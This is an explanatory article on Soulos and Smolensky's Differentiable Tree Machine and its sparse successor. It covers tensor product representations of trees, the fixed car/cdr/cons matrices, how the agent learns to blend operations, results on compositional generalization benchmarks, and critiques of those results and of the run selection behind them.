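# Paul Smolensky and Paul Soulos's differentiable tree operations for compositional generalization

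## How a tree can be written as a vector and taken apart by linear algebra

The Differentiable Tree Machine (DTM) is a neural network that turns one tree into another, for instance the parse of an English sentence into a tree for its logical form. It applies a sequence of operations, each of which takes the left subtree of a tree, takes the right subtree, or joins two trees under a new root. The network learns which operation to apply to which tree, but the operations themselves are matrices that its designers fixed in advance. Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced the machine in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The first author, Paul Soulos, is at Johns Hopkins University. The machine's way of writing a tree as a vector comes from a 1990 paper by co-author Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist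 at Johns Hopkins and Microsoft Research.

The machine addresses compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Neural networks often perform well on their training data but poorly on test examples that differ from it systematically. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained Transformers (the design behind today's language models) and the older LSTMs to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Both were nearly perfect on sentences like those in training but poor on new combinations of the same material.

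Kim and Linzen also distinguished two kinds of compositional generalization. Lexical generalization means handling a familiar structure that contains a new word or a known word in a new position. For example, a network trained on "the fox kissed my blue giraffe" is tested on "the fox kissed my striped giraffe", never having seen "striped". Structural generalization means handling a structure that was not in training, such as a deeper tree. For example, a network trained on sentences with at most two adjectives, such as "the fox kissed my blue giraffe", is tested on "the fox kissed my tall thin happy blue giraffe". The networks in *COGS* did much worse on structural generalization. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) even calls lexical generalization "smart template filling". That description fits a known word in a new position, but it understates the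 difficulty of a word absent from training, which the network has had no chance to learn about.

### The challenge of 1988 and Smolensky's answer

The debate behind this work goes back to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, in which Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". The obvious explanation is that people build both thoughts from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks' representations have no such parts, and that a network wired to have them would only be the hardware on which an ordinary symbolic system runs.

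Smolensky's work began as a reply to the argument that a network needs some way to represent structured objects such as trees. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he accepted this, but he didn't want networks merely to implement symbolic programs, because he thought such a network would be as brittle as the program. He wanted to write a whole structure as a pattern of numbers, so that the continuous mathematics of networks could act on it directly.

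The encoding has to tie each word to its place, because adding up the word vectors ignores order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which reports finding Smolensky's kind of structure inside ordinary networks, gives the example of "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", which have the same sum.

Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation (TPR), splits a structure into roles and fillers. A role is a position in the structure, and a filler is the symbol that occupies it. Each role gets a vector r and each filler a vector f. The outer product f ⊗ r, which is the same as f rᵀ, binds the two: it is a table of numbers in which every entry of f multiplies every entry of r. The structure as a whole is the sum of these tables:

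T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

A small example shows how the parts can be recovered from the sum. Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" be (0, 1), and leave out the verb. Let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role be (0.8, −0.6). Binding "cats" to subject gives a table with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), and binding "dogs" to object gives one with rows (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). Their sum T has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying T by the subject vector recovers the subject. The first row gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the second gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), or "cats". Swapping the two animals swaps the rows of T, and the same multiplication then gives "dogs".

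This works because the two role vectors are orthonormal: each has length 1, and the product of one with the other is 0. In general

T rᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ (rⱼ · rᵢ) = fᵢ

since every term but one vanishes. Smolensky proved that exact recovery needs less than this. It is enough that the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, though one must then multiply by a separately computed "unbinding" vector instead of by the role itself. If the roles overlap and one uses the role vectors anyway, the other fillers leak into the answer in proportion to the overlap. Soulos and colleagues avoid the issue by generating orthonormal roles, one for every position a tree could have.

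### Why a network can learn with linear operations

Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the error would change if each adjustable number in the network rose slightly, then moves each number in the direction that lowers the error. A symbolic program has no useful gradient. Suppose a program takes the left subtree whenever one score exceeds another, and the right subtree otherwise. A slight change in a score almost always leaves the output unchanged, so the slope is zero. Where the two scores are equal, the output jumps and the slope does not exist.

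*Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (Thomm, Hersche and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that modifies the DTM, mentions reinforcement learning and search as other ways around the obstacle. Reinforcement learning has its own problems with ill-defined gradients. The Neural-Symbolic Stack Machine, which uses search, has to find a correct sequence of instructions during training before it has a target to learn from.

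A linear operation is multiplication by a matrix. Its output changes in proportion to its input, so an error at the output translates directly into a correction earlier in the computation. The results of two operations are also vectors in the same space, so the machine can take 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. This blending uses a weighted sum of several trees or results instead of a single one, so the machine can change its choice of operation gradually by adjusting the weights.

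Smolensky showed in 1990 that the basic tree operations are linear on his representation. Soulos and colleagues later placed these operations inside a network that trains end to end.

### The matrices for car, cdr and cons

The three operations and their names come from the programming language Lisp. Car takes the left subtree, cdr takes the right subtree, and cons joins two trees under a new root. In the machine's 2024 successor, car and cdr are called left and right. With conditional branching and a test for equality added, the three operations can express any computation.

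Name each position in a binary tree by the path that leads to it from the root, with 0 for a left turn and 1 for a right turn. Then r₀ is the role of the root's left child, and r₀₁ is the role of that child's right child. Fix a maximum depth D. With I for the identity matrix on fillers, and the sums running over all paths x shorter than D, the operations are

car(T) = D₀T, where D₀ = I ⊗ Σₓ rₓ r₀ₓᵀ

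cdr(T) = D₁T, where D₁ = I ⊗ Σₓ rₓ r₁ₓᵀ

cons(T₀, T₁) = E₀T₀ + E₁T₁, where E₀ = I ⊗ Σₓ r₀ₓ rₓᵀ and E₁ = I ⊗ Σₓ r₁ₓ rₓᵀ

Each term rₓ r₀ₓᵀ in D₀ maps the role r₀ₓ to rₓ and every other role to zero. It therefore moves whatever is at position 0x up one level by removing the leading 0 from its address. The sum does this for every position in the left subtree at once, and it deletes the root and the right subtree because their roles match no term. D₁ moves the right subtree up in the same way and deletes the rest. E₀ adds a 0 to the front of every address, which moves a whole tree down to become a left subtree, and E₁ does the same on the right. Cons leaves the new root empty, and the machine can fill it with a symbol s by adding s ⊗ r_root.

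Because of the condition "shorter than D", cons deletes any symbol already at the maximum depth, since there is no lower position to move it to. The depth limit must therefore be large enough for any intermediate tree the machine builds while computing the answer.

Soulos and colleagues base their argument for generalization on two features of these formulas. The identity matrix I leaves every filler unchanged, so the operations move a word never seen in training around the tree exactly as they move a familiar one. The same matrix also works on a tree of any shape within the depth limit, so it can handle a longer noun phrase without modification. Both points are sound, but they apply only to the operations. A learned component, the agent, still has to choose the right operations for an unfamiliar tree, and the algebra does not guarantee that it will.

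### A worked example

Take a depth limit of 2, which allows seven positions. The tree has S at the root, a left child X with children a and b, and a right child c with no children. Its encoding is

T = S ⊗ r_root + X ⊗ r₀ + c ⊗ r₁ + a ⊗ r₀₀ + b ⊗ r₀₁

With this limit, the sum in D₀ has three terms, r_root r₀ᵀ + r₀ r₀₀ᵀ + r₁ r₀₁ᵀ. When D₀ is applied to T, the first term moves X to the root, and the other two move a and b up one level to become its children. S and c disappear. Cdr leaves only c, which moves to the root. The last column of the table shows a mixture of the two results.

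| Position | T | car(T) | cdr(T) | 0.8 car(T) + 0.2 cdr(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | S | X | c | 0.8X + 0.2c |
| left child (0) | X | a | empty | 0.8a |
| right child (1) | c | b | empty | 0.8b |
| 00 | a | empty | empty | empty |
| 01 | b | empty | empty | empty |
| 10 | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| 11 | empty | empty | empty | empty |

The root of the blend holds 0.8X + 0.2c, which is not a symbol. Smolensky noted in 1990 that the sum of two trees' encodings need not encode a tree. Learning can still use such a blend. Suppose the correct answer is the left subtree, and the vectors for X and c are orthonormal. The squared error at the root is then 0.08. Raising the weight on car to 0.9 and lowering the weight on cdr to 0.1 reduces the error to 0.02. Gradient descent can follow that slope, but an outright choice of cdr would give it no slope toward car.

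A blend can also go through further operations, so the machine in effect runs two programs at once, each with its own weight. Because car is linear, applying it to the blend gives 0.8 times car(car(T)) plus 0.2 times car(cdr(T)). Here the result is 0.8a at the root, because c has no left child.

Applying cons to car(T) and cdr(T), with S as the new root, rebuilds T exactly. Swapping the two arguments gives S with c on the left and X, with a and b still below it, on the right. This reorders whole phrases, the kind of change needed to turn an English sentence into its logical form. But if T itself is an argument to cons, a and b are lost, because they already sit at depth 2 and cons would push them past the maximum depth.

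### What the encoding costs

Exact recovery requires large encodings for deep trees. A binary tree of depth D has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^D = 2^(D+1) − 1 positions. Each position needs its own role, and a set of orthonormal vectors cannot have more members than each vector has entries. At depth 10, the machine therefore needs 2,047 roles, each a vector with 2,047 entries. At depth 12, it needs 8,191 roles, each with 8,191 entries. In the sentences that Soulos and colleagues used, each extra adjective in a noun phrase adds one level to the tree, which roughly doubles the size of the encoding.

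The size of the encoding depends on the length of the symbol vectors as well as the number of roles. Soulos and colleagues gave each symbol a vector as long as the vocabulary, a little over a hundred entries in most of their tasks, so a tree at depth 12 takes up more than 800,000 numbers. Nearly all of these numbers represent empty positions, and a tree with only a root would take up just as much memory. The parse of one of their sample sentences, "some crocodile washed our happy thin donkey", has 22 labelled nodes, while the encoding for that task, at depth 10, has 2,047 positions.

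Shorter role vectors would save space but make the encoding inexact. Smolensky calculated that with random roles, the number of bindings that fit before the leakage matches the signal grows only as the square root of the vector's length. He conservatively estimated that random vectors of 2,047 entries reach that point at about 58 bindings. That might be good enough for a single lookup, but the DTM runs up to 28 operations in a row, and noise from each would carry into the next. Soulos and colleagues kept the encoding exact and left compression to later work.

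In *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) wanted to test the original machine on a program-translation dataset with trees of depth 14 and a set of database questions with trees of depth 16. Those depths require 32,767 and 131,071 roles, and they could not fit even one example from either dataset into memory. Their successor to the machine stores only the positions that hold a symbol.

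## How the machine learns which operations to apply

The 2023 machine keeps a memory of trees, each in the vector form described above. The memory starts with only the input tree. At every step an interpreter, made up of the fixed matrices for car, cdr and cons, makes one new tree from the trees in memory and adds it to them. The tree from the last step is the output. The agent, the learned part of the machine, makes the choices at each step.

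The machine can swap the two halves of the tree in the worked example in three steps. Step 1 applies car to the input and stores X with its children. Step 2 applies cdr to the input and stores c. Step 3 applies cons to the two stored trees in reverse order, with S as the new root. The machine keeps every tree, not just the latest, because step 2 uses the original tree after step 1 has produced a different one.

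### One step in detail

A tree's encoding can contain more than 800,000 numbers, but the agent works with vectors of only 64. A learned matrix, W_shrink, compresses each tree in memory to a vector of that length, called a token. Two other tokens represent the choice of operation and the choice of a new root symbol. All the tokens go through a standard Transformer layer, which uses attention to update each token with information from the others.

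Three small matrices then turn the tokens into decisions. W_op converts the operation token into three scores, one per operation. W_arg converts each tree's token into four scores, which rate that tree as the argument of car, the argument of cdr, and the left and right arguments of cons. W_root converts the root token into a symbol vector s. A function called softmax turns each set of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Because every weight is positive, every option contributes at least a little to the result, and gradient descent can still raise its weight.

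Each argument is a blend of everything in memory. If memory holds trees T₀ to Tₖ, the argument of car is

T_car = a₀T₀ + a₁T₁ + … + aₖTₖ

where the a's are the weights for that argument. The other three arguments have weights of their own. The interpreter then computes the new tree O:

O = w_car car(T_car) + w_cdr cdr(T_cdr) + w_cons (cons(T_cons0, T_cons1) + s ⊗ r_root)

All three operations run at every step, and the w's set how much of each result goes into O. The machine writes O to the next memory slot and uses W_shrink to compress it into a token, which joins the others for the next step. The older tokens enter that step as the previous layer's outputs. Each step adds one token, so the first step handles three tokens and the 28th handles thirty.

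Soulos and colleagues fixed the number of steps before training. If a task needed at least X operations, they tried X + 2 steps and twice that number. Their released code uses 12 steps for a task with chains of up to four car and cdr operations, 16 for converting between active sentences and logical forms, and 28 for passive sentences. Users therefore have to know roughly how many operations a solution needs before training begins. Extra steps do little harm, because the agent can store a tree that no later step uses, as long as the last step produces the answer.

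Each step also has its own Transformer layer, so a longer program requires a larger network. Thomm and colleagues tried using the same layer for every step, but training did not converge. With separate layers, the trained machine cannot take extra steps for a tree that needs them.

### Learning from the final tree alone

The training data pairs each input tree with the correct output tree and gives no record of the operations in between. Let T̂ be the machine's final tree and N the set of positions that hold a symbol in the correct tree. As in the previous section, T̂ rₙ recovers whatever the final tree has at position n. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is

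the mean over n in N of ‖T̂ rₙ − fₙ‖², plus a penalty on the size of T̂ rₙ at positions outside N

The first part compares symbols at the positions that should contain them. Without the second part, the machine could output the right tree with extra material below it and not be penalized.

Because every operation in the chain is linear and softmax is smooth, training can use the error in the final tree to correct every weight at every earlier step. Early in training, the agent blends operations heavily. By the end, its weights are nearly one-hot (one is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0), although no term in the loss rewards this.

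The likely reason is that errors from blending compound. The correct answer is a single tree with a pure symbol at each position, and a blend usually leaves traces of other trees. If twenty operations in a row each give the right choice a weight of 0.95, the intended program contributes 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of the final tree. At 0.999 per step, it contributes 98 per cent. So the ordinary loss already pushes the agent towards sharp choices wherever the alternatives would give different trees. When two memory slots hold the same tree, blending them is harmless, and the loss does not push the agent to pick one.

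### What happens without blending

If the agent ends up making discrete choices, it might seem simpler to require them from the start. Soulos and colleagues tested this with a method that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed for training networks that must choose among discrete options. Given probabilities πᵢ for the options, the method adds random noise gᵢ to the logarithm of each and computes

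yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The noise makes each result a random draw in which more likely options are chosen more often. The temperature τ controls how close the draw comes to picking a single option. When τ is near zero, the draw is almost one-hot, but the gradients vary widely from one draw to the next. Higher temperatures make the gradients steadier but spread the weight across several options. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training.

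On the task of converting between active sentences and logical forms, the ordinary machine had an accuracy of 1.00 on every test. When the machine used Gumbel-Softmax to select the arguments and ordinary softmax to select the operations, mean accuracy over five runs fell to between 0.068 and 0.094, depending on the test. When it used Gumbel-Softmax to select the operations, mean accuracy was 0.00 with either method for the arguments.

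The standard deviations in the first case are exactly twice the means, as one would expect if four of the five runs scored zero and the fifth got about 43 per cent of the training examples right. Accuracy was as poor on the training data as on the test data, so the discrete versions failed to learn the task, and the experiment doesn't show how well a discrete machine would generalize if it did learn.

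Soulos and colleagues' conclusion that their network cannot learn the task without blending is slightly too strong. It makes sense that blending helps, since a random draw tries one program at a time and nearly all programs of this length are wrong. But the settings they report searching do not include the temperature, on which Gumbel-Softmax depends. The result is good evidence against this way of forcing discrete choices in this machine, but weaker evidence against other ways, such as blending at first and moving to discrete choices later.

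### Reading a trained run as a program

Once the weights are nearly one-hot, each step can be read as a line of code that applies one operation to one or two identifiable trees. Soulos and colleagues traced a 28-step run that turned a logical form into a passive sentence, and found that it used a method they had not designed.

The passive contains two words, "was" and "by", that the logical form lacks. The machine learned to add a word with nothing beneath it, although none of the three operations seems able to do this, since cons needs two trees to join. It first takes cdr of a tree with only one child, which gives an empty tree. It then uses the empty tree as both arguments of cons and writes the new word at the root, which leaves a tree consisting of that word alone. In the traced run, cdr came at step 2 and the new word at step 3.

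The following program uses the trick to produce "a fox was kissed by my blue giraffe". It is a hand-made illustration, shorter than the machine's own run. The input has the verb on the left and the two noun phrases on the right, with the giraffe phrase first. The capital letters are the dataset's grammatical labels.

| Step | Operation | Tree stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car of the input | V over "kissed" |
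| 2 | cdr of tree 1 | empty |
| 3 | cdr of the input | both noun phrases |
| 4 | car of tree 3 | "my blue giraffe" |
| 5 | cdr of tree 3 | "a fox" |
| 6 | cons of trees 2 and 2, root "by" | "by" |
| 7 | cons of trees 6 and 2, root PPS | PPS over "by" |
| 8 | cons of trees 7 and 4, root PPPS | "by my blue giraffe" |
| 9 | cons of trees 1 and 8, root VPPS | "kissed by my blue giraffe" |
| 10 | cons of trees 2 and 2, root "was" | "was" |
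| 11 | cons of trees 10 and 2, root AUXPS | AUXPS over "was" |
| 12 | cons of trees 11 and 9, root VP | "was kissed by my blue giraffe" |
| 13 | cons of trees 5 and 12, root S | the whole sentence |

The agent has to write "was" and "by" itself, so it must have learned them. It never handles "blue" separately, because the adjective moves with its noun phrase at step 4. The same thirteen lines would therefore work for an unfamiliar adjective, or for three adjectives instead of one.

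A trace like this is more informative than most of what one can extract from a neural network, because it lists the actual computation. It does not explain the agent's choices, which come from ordinary Transformer layers that are as hard to interpret here as anywhere else.

### The sparse redesign of 2024

Most of the original machine's learned weights are in W_shrink, rather than in the Transformer layers that choose operations. W_shrink has a separate set of weights for every entry of a tree's encoding, including entries for positions that are almost always empty. The released settings for the active-sentence task allow a depth of 12. With that depth and a vocabulary of 112 symbols, W_shrink has about 59 million weights (8,191 × 112 × 64), while the sixteen Transformer layers together have fewer than a million.

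The Sparse Differentiable Tree Machine (sDTM), which Soulos and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, changes both the storage and the compression. It stores a tree in a format called Sparse Coordinate Trees, a list of filled positions, each an integer paired with a symbol vector.

The root is number 1. Every other position's number, written in binary and read from right to left, gives the path from the root, with 0 for left, 1 for right and the leading 1 ignored. The number 6 is 110 in binary, so its path is left, then right. In the worked example, S is at 1, X at 2, c at 3, a at 4 and b at 6.

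The first turn from the root is the last binary digit, so everything in the left subtree has an even number. To perform car, the machine keeps the even numbers and shifts each one right by one bit, which drops the last digit and halves the number. Positions 2, 4 and 6 become 1, 2 and 3, so X moves to the root with a and b as its children, just as when D₀ multiplied the full encoding. For cdr, the machine keeps the odd numbers above 1 and shifts them the same way, which moves c from 3 to 1. Cons reverses the shift. It doubles every number in the left argument, doubles every number in the right argument and adds 1, and puts the new symbol at 1.

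The shifts need no gradient because they follow a fixed rule. The symbol vectors and blending weights are still continuous, and the machine blends two trees by adding their weighted vectors wherever the position numbers match. Deep positions also take less memory than before, since a position at depth 16 needs only a 17-bit integer instead of a long role vector.

In terms of the earlier algebra, the new format is a tensor product representation with one-hot roles, in which each position's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The encoding is then a table with one column per position, and the machine doesn't store the empty columns. Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that one-hot roles give up any similarity between positions. Overlapping role vectors could represent two positions as similar, so that what a network learned about one would carry over to the other. One-hot roles lose this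 possibility, which Smolensky's general scheme allows, but the 2023 machine's orthonormal roles didn't overlap either.

The sDTM replaces W_shrink with attention pooling, which computes a weighted average over the filled nodes of a tree. Learned parameters determine each node's weight. The sDTM uses the same parameters for every node, so their number does not grow with the depth of the tree.

Blending reduces the memory that sparse storage saves. A blend of several trees has a filled position wherever any of them does, so trees that start out nearly empty fill up over many steps, especially early in training, when the agent blends most. Pruning limits this by keeping only a set number of positions in each tree, those with the largest vectors. This is an approximation, because a low-weight part of a blend might have been the start of the right program, and no gradient can strengthen it once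 the machine discards it.

For the active-sentence task, Soulos and colleagues report the following costs:

| Machine | Parameters | Memory | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTM | 72 million | 12.3 GB | 34 |
| sDTM | 1 million | 9.7 GB | 2.5 |
| sDTM with pruning | 1 million | 1.8 GB | 1 |

The new storage and pooling account for all of the reduction in parameters and make the machine more than 13 times as fast, but they cut memory use by only about a fifth. Most of the memory saving comes from pruning.

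The redesign also removes the requirement that inputs and outputs be trees. For a sequence such as a plain sentence, the sDTM starts with one tree per word in memory, each with only a root. No parser supplies structure, so the agent must build whatever it needs with cons. The output is still a tree, and reading its leaves from left to right gives the output sequence. Soulos and colleagues also replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among symbols. Cross-entropy depends on the probability the machine assigns to the correct symbol. They still set the number of layers separately for each task.

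## How it performs on unseen words and structures

Soulos and colleagues built a dataset called Basic Sentence Transforms to test the 2023 machine. It has four tasks with 10,000 training examples each, and each example pairs an input tree with the correct output tree. Three of the tasks require converting between English sentences and logical forms. One uses active sentences and goes in both directions, another does the same with passive sentences, and the third mixes active and passive sentences but only converts them to logical form.

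In the remaining task, CAR-CDR-SEQ, the network has to extract one piece of a sentence. A symbol at the root of the input stands for a chain of one to four car and cdr operations, so there are 30 possible chains (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). If the sentence is "the goat was bought by the round rose" and the symbol is CDDDDR, the answer is "the round rose", which is what remains after four cdr operations. The network receives each symbol as a single unit and can't see its letters, so it has to learn the meaning of all 30 from examples.

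Each task has an ordinary test, with examples like those in training, and two out-of-distribution tests. The lexical test uses adjectives that never occur in training. The structural test uses familiar adjectives but has three or four per sentence, while training sentences have at most two, spread at random over the two noun phrases. The deepest trees in the structural test are therefore two levels deeper than the deepest training trees.

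### Scores on the four tasks

Soulos and colleagues compared the DTM with four other networks. The Transformer and the LSTM read and wrote each tree as a bracketed sequence. The Tree2Tree LSTM and the Tree Transformer work on trees directly. All four scored at least 0.99 on the ordinary test of every task. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs on the other two tests.

| Task | Test | DTM | Transformer | LSTM | Tree2Tree LSTM | Tree Transformer |
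|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active ↔ logical | lexical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Active ↔ logical | structural | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Passive ↔ logical | lexical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Passive ↔ logical | structural | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Active and passive → logical | lexical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Active and passive → logical | structural | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
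| CAR-CDR-SEQ | lexical | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| CAR-CDR-SEQ | structural | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The baselines scored between 47% and 74% on CAR-CDR-SEQ, so the figure of "less than 30%" in the paper's abstract is true only of the three language tasks.

Four baselines with different designs all had a lexical score of 0.66 on CAR-CDR-SEQ, with no variation between runs. The simplest explanation is that about two-thirds of the answers are parts of the sentence that contain no new adjective, so the network doesn't have to write an unfamiliar word for them. If so, the baselines failed on essentially every example that required writing one.

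CAR-CDR-SEQ was the only task the DTM did not master. The DTM scored only 0.95 on the training data, so most of the shortfall came from difficulty learning the task rather than generalizing from it. Soulos and colleagues suspected that tuning the DTM for this task would help. When Thomm and colleagues reran the DTM with newer code, it scored 0.99 in training and 0.96 on the structural test.

I would not read much into the baselines' zeros on the lexical tests.

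A standard network writes a word by scoring every word in its vocabulary with learned weights, and a word absent from training never gets useful weights. The DTM doesn't have to write the adjective, because it moves the whole noun phrase. The zeros also depend on the details of the data. In a shorter version of the paper from June 2023, which used an earlier dataset, Soulos and colleagues reported lexical scores of 0.31 to 0.37 for the Transformer and the LSTM, with structural scores nearly the same as in the table.

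The baselines' failures on unseen structures are more informative, because every word in those sentences had appeared in training. Even the two networks that work directly on trees scored at most 0.19 on the language tasks. Soulos and colleagues took this as a sign that how a network processes trees matters more than how it encodes them.

All four baselines were small networks trained from scratch on the 10,000 examples. The Transformer had one encoder layer and three decoder layers. Their scores are not evidence of how today's large pretrained models would perform, because those models have already been trained on many long noun phrases.

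### What the fixed operations contribute

To test the fixed operations more directly, Soulos and colleagues replaced the matrices for car, cdr and cons with random ones on the active-sentence task and trained them along with the rest of the machine.

| Test | Fixed operations | Learned operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary test | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Lexical | 1.00 | 0.99 |
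| Structural | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The lexical score hardly changed because the learned matrices still act only on roles and leave the fillers unchanged.

The algebra also accounts for the structural drop. A learned version of car has to learn separately for each position in the left subtree that the symbol there should move up one level. If no training tree has a symbol at some deep position, the part of the matrix that handles that position only multiplies zeros during training, so it gets no gradient and learns nothing about where to send a symbol. The fixed matrix has the right entry there from the start. The remaining 0.35 may come from sentences that split their adjectives between the two noun phrases, such as two in one and one in the other, and so fill only positions that some training tree also filled.

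The 2023 paper compares two machines that differ only in whether their matrices are fixed or learned from random starting values. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the fixed operations cause the structural generalization, but it covers only one task. A method that learned one rule and applied it at every depth might do better.

### Generalization or invariance

Thomm and colleagues at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reran the DTM on all four tasks and got structural scores of 0.96 to 1.00. They accept the scores but dispute what they show, arguing that the DTM does so well because the same operations solve both the training and test trees.

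The thirteen-line program for passive sentences in the previous section works unchanged when a noun phrase gains adjectives. In the active-sentence task, the agent needs only to tell a sentence from a logical form to choose between the two directions. It can do this from the nodes just below the root, and the new adjectives are all near the leaves. In CAR-CDR-SEQ, the symbol at the root determines the operations, and all 30 symbols occur in training. Thomm and colleagues conclude that the machine is invariant to the changes in these tests, rather than good at generalizing more broadly.

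They designed a new task, tree reversal, in which a larger tree does need more operations. The machine has to swap the children of every node that has two, which reverses the sentence's word order. The input trees are the same as in the active-sentence task.

A sentence without adjectives has four such branching nodes, and each adjective adds one. Each swap takes three operations, as in the previous section, so the training trees need 12 to 18 operations and the trees in the structural test need 21 to 24.

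Thomm and colleagues tested the DTM and their own variant, Differentiable Tree Experts (DTE). In the DTE, all steps share 16 layers, called experts, whereas the DTM has a separate layer for each step. A learned router weights each expert's output at each step. The DTE trained successfully, unlike a single shared layer, and matched the DTM on the original four tasks. A further version, the Terminating DTE, also learns how many steps to take, but only one number per task, not one per tree.

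In the initial reversal runs, the DTM averaged 0.23 on the ordinary test and the DTE 0.37. Thomm and colleagues then gave the machines 56 steps and wider layers, with one run of each:

| Test | DTM | DTE | Terminating DTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary test | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lexical | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Structural | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The DTE reversed every tree in the ordinary test and every tree with new adjectives, but none with three or four adjectives. It had 56 steps, more than twice what the largest trees need, so a lack of steps cannot explain the failure. These scores come from a single run, which is weak evidence for exact values, but every model in the earlier, repeated runs also scored zero on the structural test.

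The DTM's lexical score of 0.05 is a problem for both sides. Thomm and colleagues attribute the lexical results to the machine's ability to move an adjective regardless of which one it is. The operations do work this way, but the agent's choices depend on compressed versions of whole trees, including their adjectives. An unfamiliar word can therefore change those choices, and apparently did in this run.

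### Is invariance enough?

One reply to Thomm and colleagues is that fixed operations are meant to provide invariance. Someone who can turn an active sentence into a passive one doesn't need a new method when the object gains a third adjective. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" also concerns the ability to use the same structure with different contents. Training on these examples doesn't guarantee this invariance, since the baselines and the machine with learned operations trained on them too and didn't acquire it.

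This reply is convincing for the original tasks, but it supports a narrower claim than the title *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* suggests. The machine can apply a program it has learned to larger or unfamiliar pieces. The tests give no evidence that it can combine familiar operations into a program it has not learned, which is also a kind of compositional generalization. CAR-CDR-SEQ could have tested this if the network had received each chain letter by letter and some chains had been left out of training.

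The machine's design, not just the agent's training, makes reversal hard. The natural method is to swap a tree's two halves, then recursively do the same to each half. But the machine has no loops or subroutines, so the agent must choose every operation separately, and a tree with a new shape requires a new sequence of choices.

The machine falls further short of the definition in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026), which requires a system to correctly evaluate every expression that its operations can generate, whatever the depth or arrangement. Handling one or two extra adjectives is a small step toward that, but a machine with a fixed depth limit and a fixed number of steps cannot achieve it, and no finite test could establish that a system has.

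The 2024 sDTM paper does not cite Thomm and colleagues, although they had thanked Soulos for code and comments and cited the paper as a manuscript in preparation. The paper does acknowledge that the Transformer agent may fail to generalize, the weakness seen in the reversal task.

### Programs, questions and commands

The sparse machine let Soulos and colleagues test the approach on data they had not designed around tree operations. The results were much more mixed than in 2023.

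FOR2LAM is a set of programs that a model must translate from an imperative language, which gives the computer a series of commands, into a functional one, which builds programs out of functions. The sDTM could train on these programs, so its sparse storage solved the memory problem it was designed to fix.

GeoQuery pairs questions about United States geography with database queries, and it is the only one of these datasets with questions written by people. On its template test, where the queries have forms that are missing from training, Soulos and colleagues report 0.20 for the sDTM and 0.79 for a Transformer, even though built-in structure should help on this kind of test. The sDTM's low score could be due to the size of the dataset, which has fewer than a thousand questions, but the Transformer had to learn from the same ones. It could also be because the sDTM starts from separate words,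 so the agent has to learn how to assemble them as well as how to transform the result.

SCAN consists of simple commands, such as "jump twice", and the sequences of actions that carry them out. The sDTM scored 0.75 on the length test, which requires longer action sequences than any in training. It scored 0.03 on the maximum compound divergence (MCD) test, which uses familiar words in combinations that are as different as possible from those in training.

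The MCD result fits Thomm and colleagues' diagnosis, since new combinations of commands are likely to need new sequences of operations. The length result is harder to interpret. A longer output may need a new program, which would count against their diagnosis, or it may need only a familiar program applied to longer pieces. Tracing the operations in a successful run, as Soulos and colleagues did for the passive sentences, could show which.

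As in 2023, the baselines in these experiments were networks trained from scratch.

### Which runs the scores include

The DTM's training is unstable, and the scores depend on how the researchers handled failed runs. In 2023, Soulos and colleagues excluded any run with training accuracy below 90 per cent. Thomm and colleagues applied a similar rule to validation accuracy and kept five of the remaining runs for each result. They suspect that blending all the operations at every step makes the gradients too weak to guide learning.

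Excluding runs with low training accuracy is defensible, because anyone using the machine could also check its training accuracy and start again. But it means that a score of 1.00 describes only the runs that learned the task. Neither paper reports how many runs failed, so a reader can't tell whether five good runs took six attempts or fifty. The rule cannot have applied to the Gumbel-Softmax experiment, where average training accuracy was below 10 per cent, so that experiment compares screened runs of the ordinary machine with unscreened runs of the discrete one.

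The 2024 paper's main scores are the best of five runs, which is a more serious form of selection. On SCAN's length test, the best run scored 0.75, but the mean was 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the other four runs averaged about 0.24. On SCAN's template test, with parse trees, the mean was 0.19 and the standard deviation 0.38, which is consistent with one run scoring about 0.95 and the other four scoring zero.

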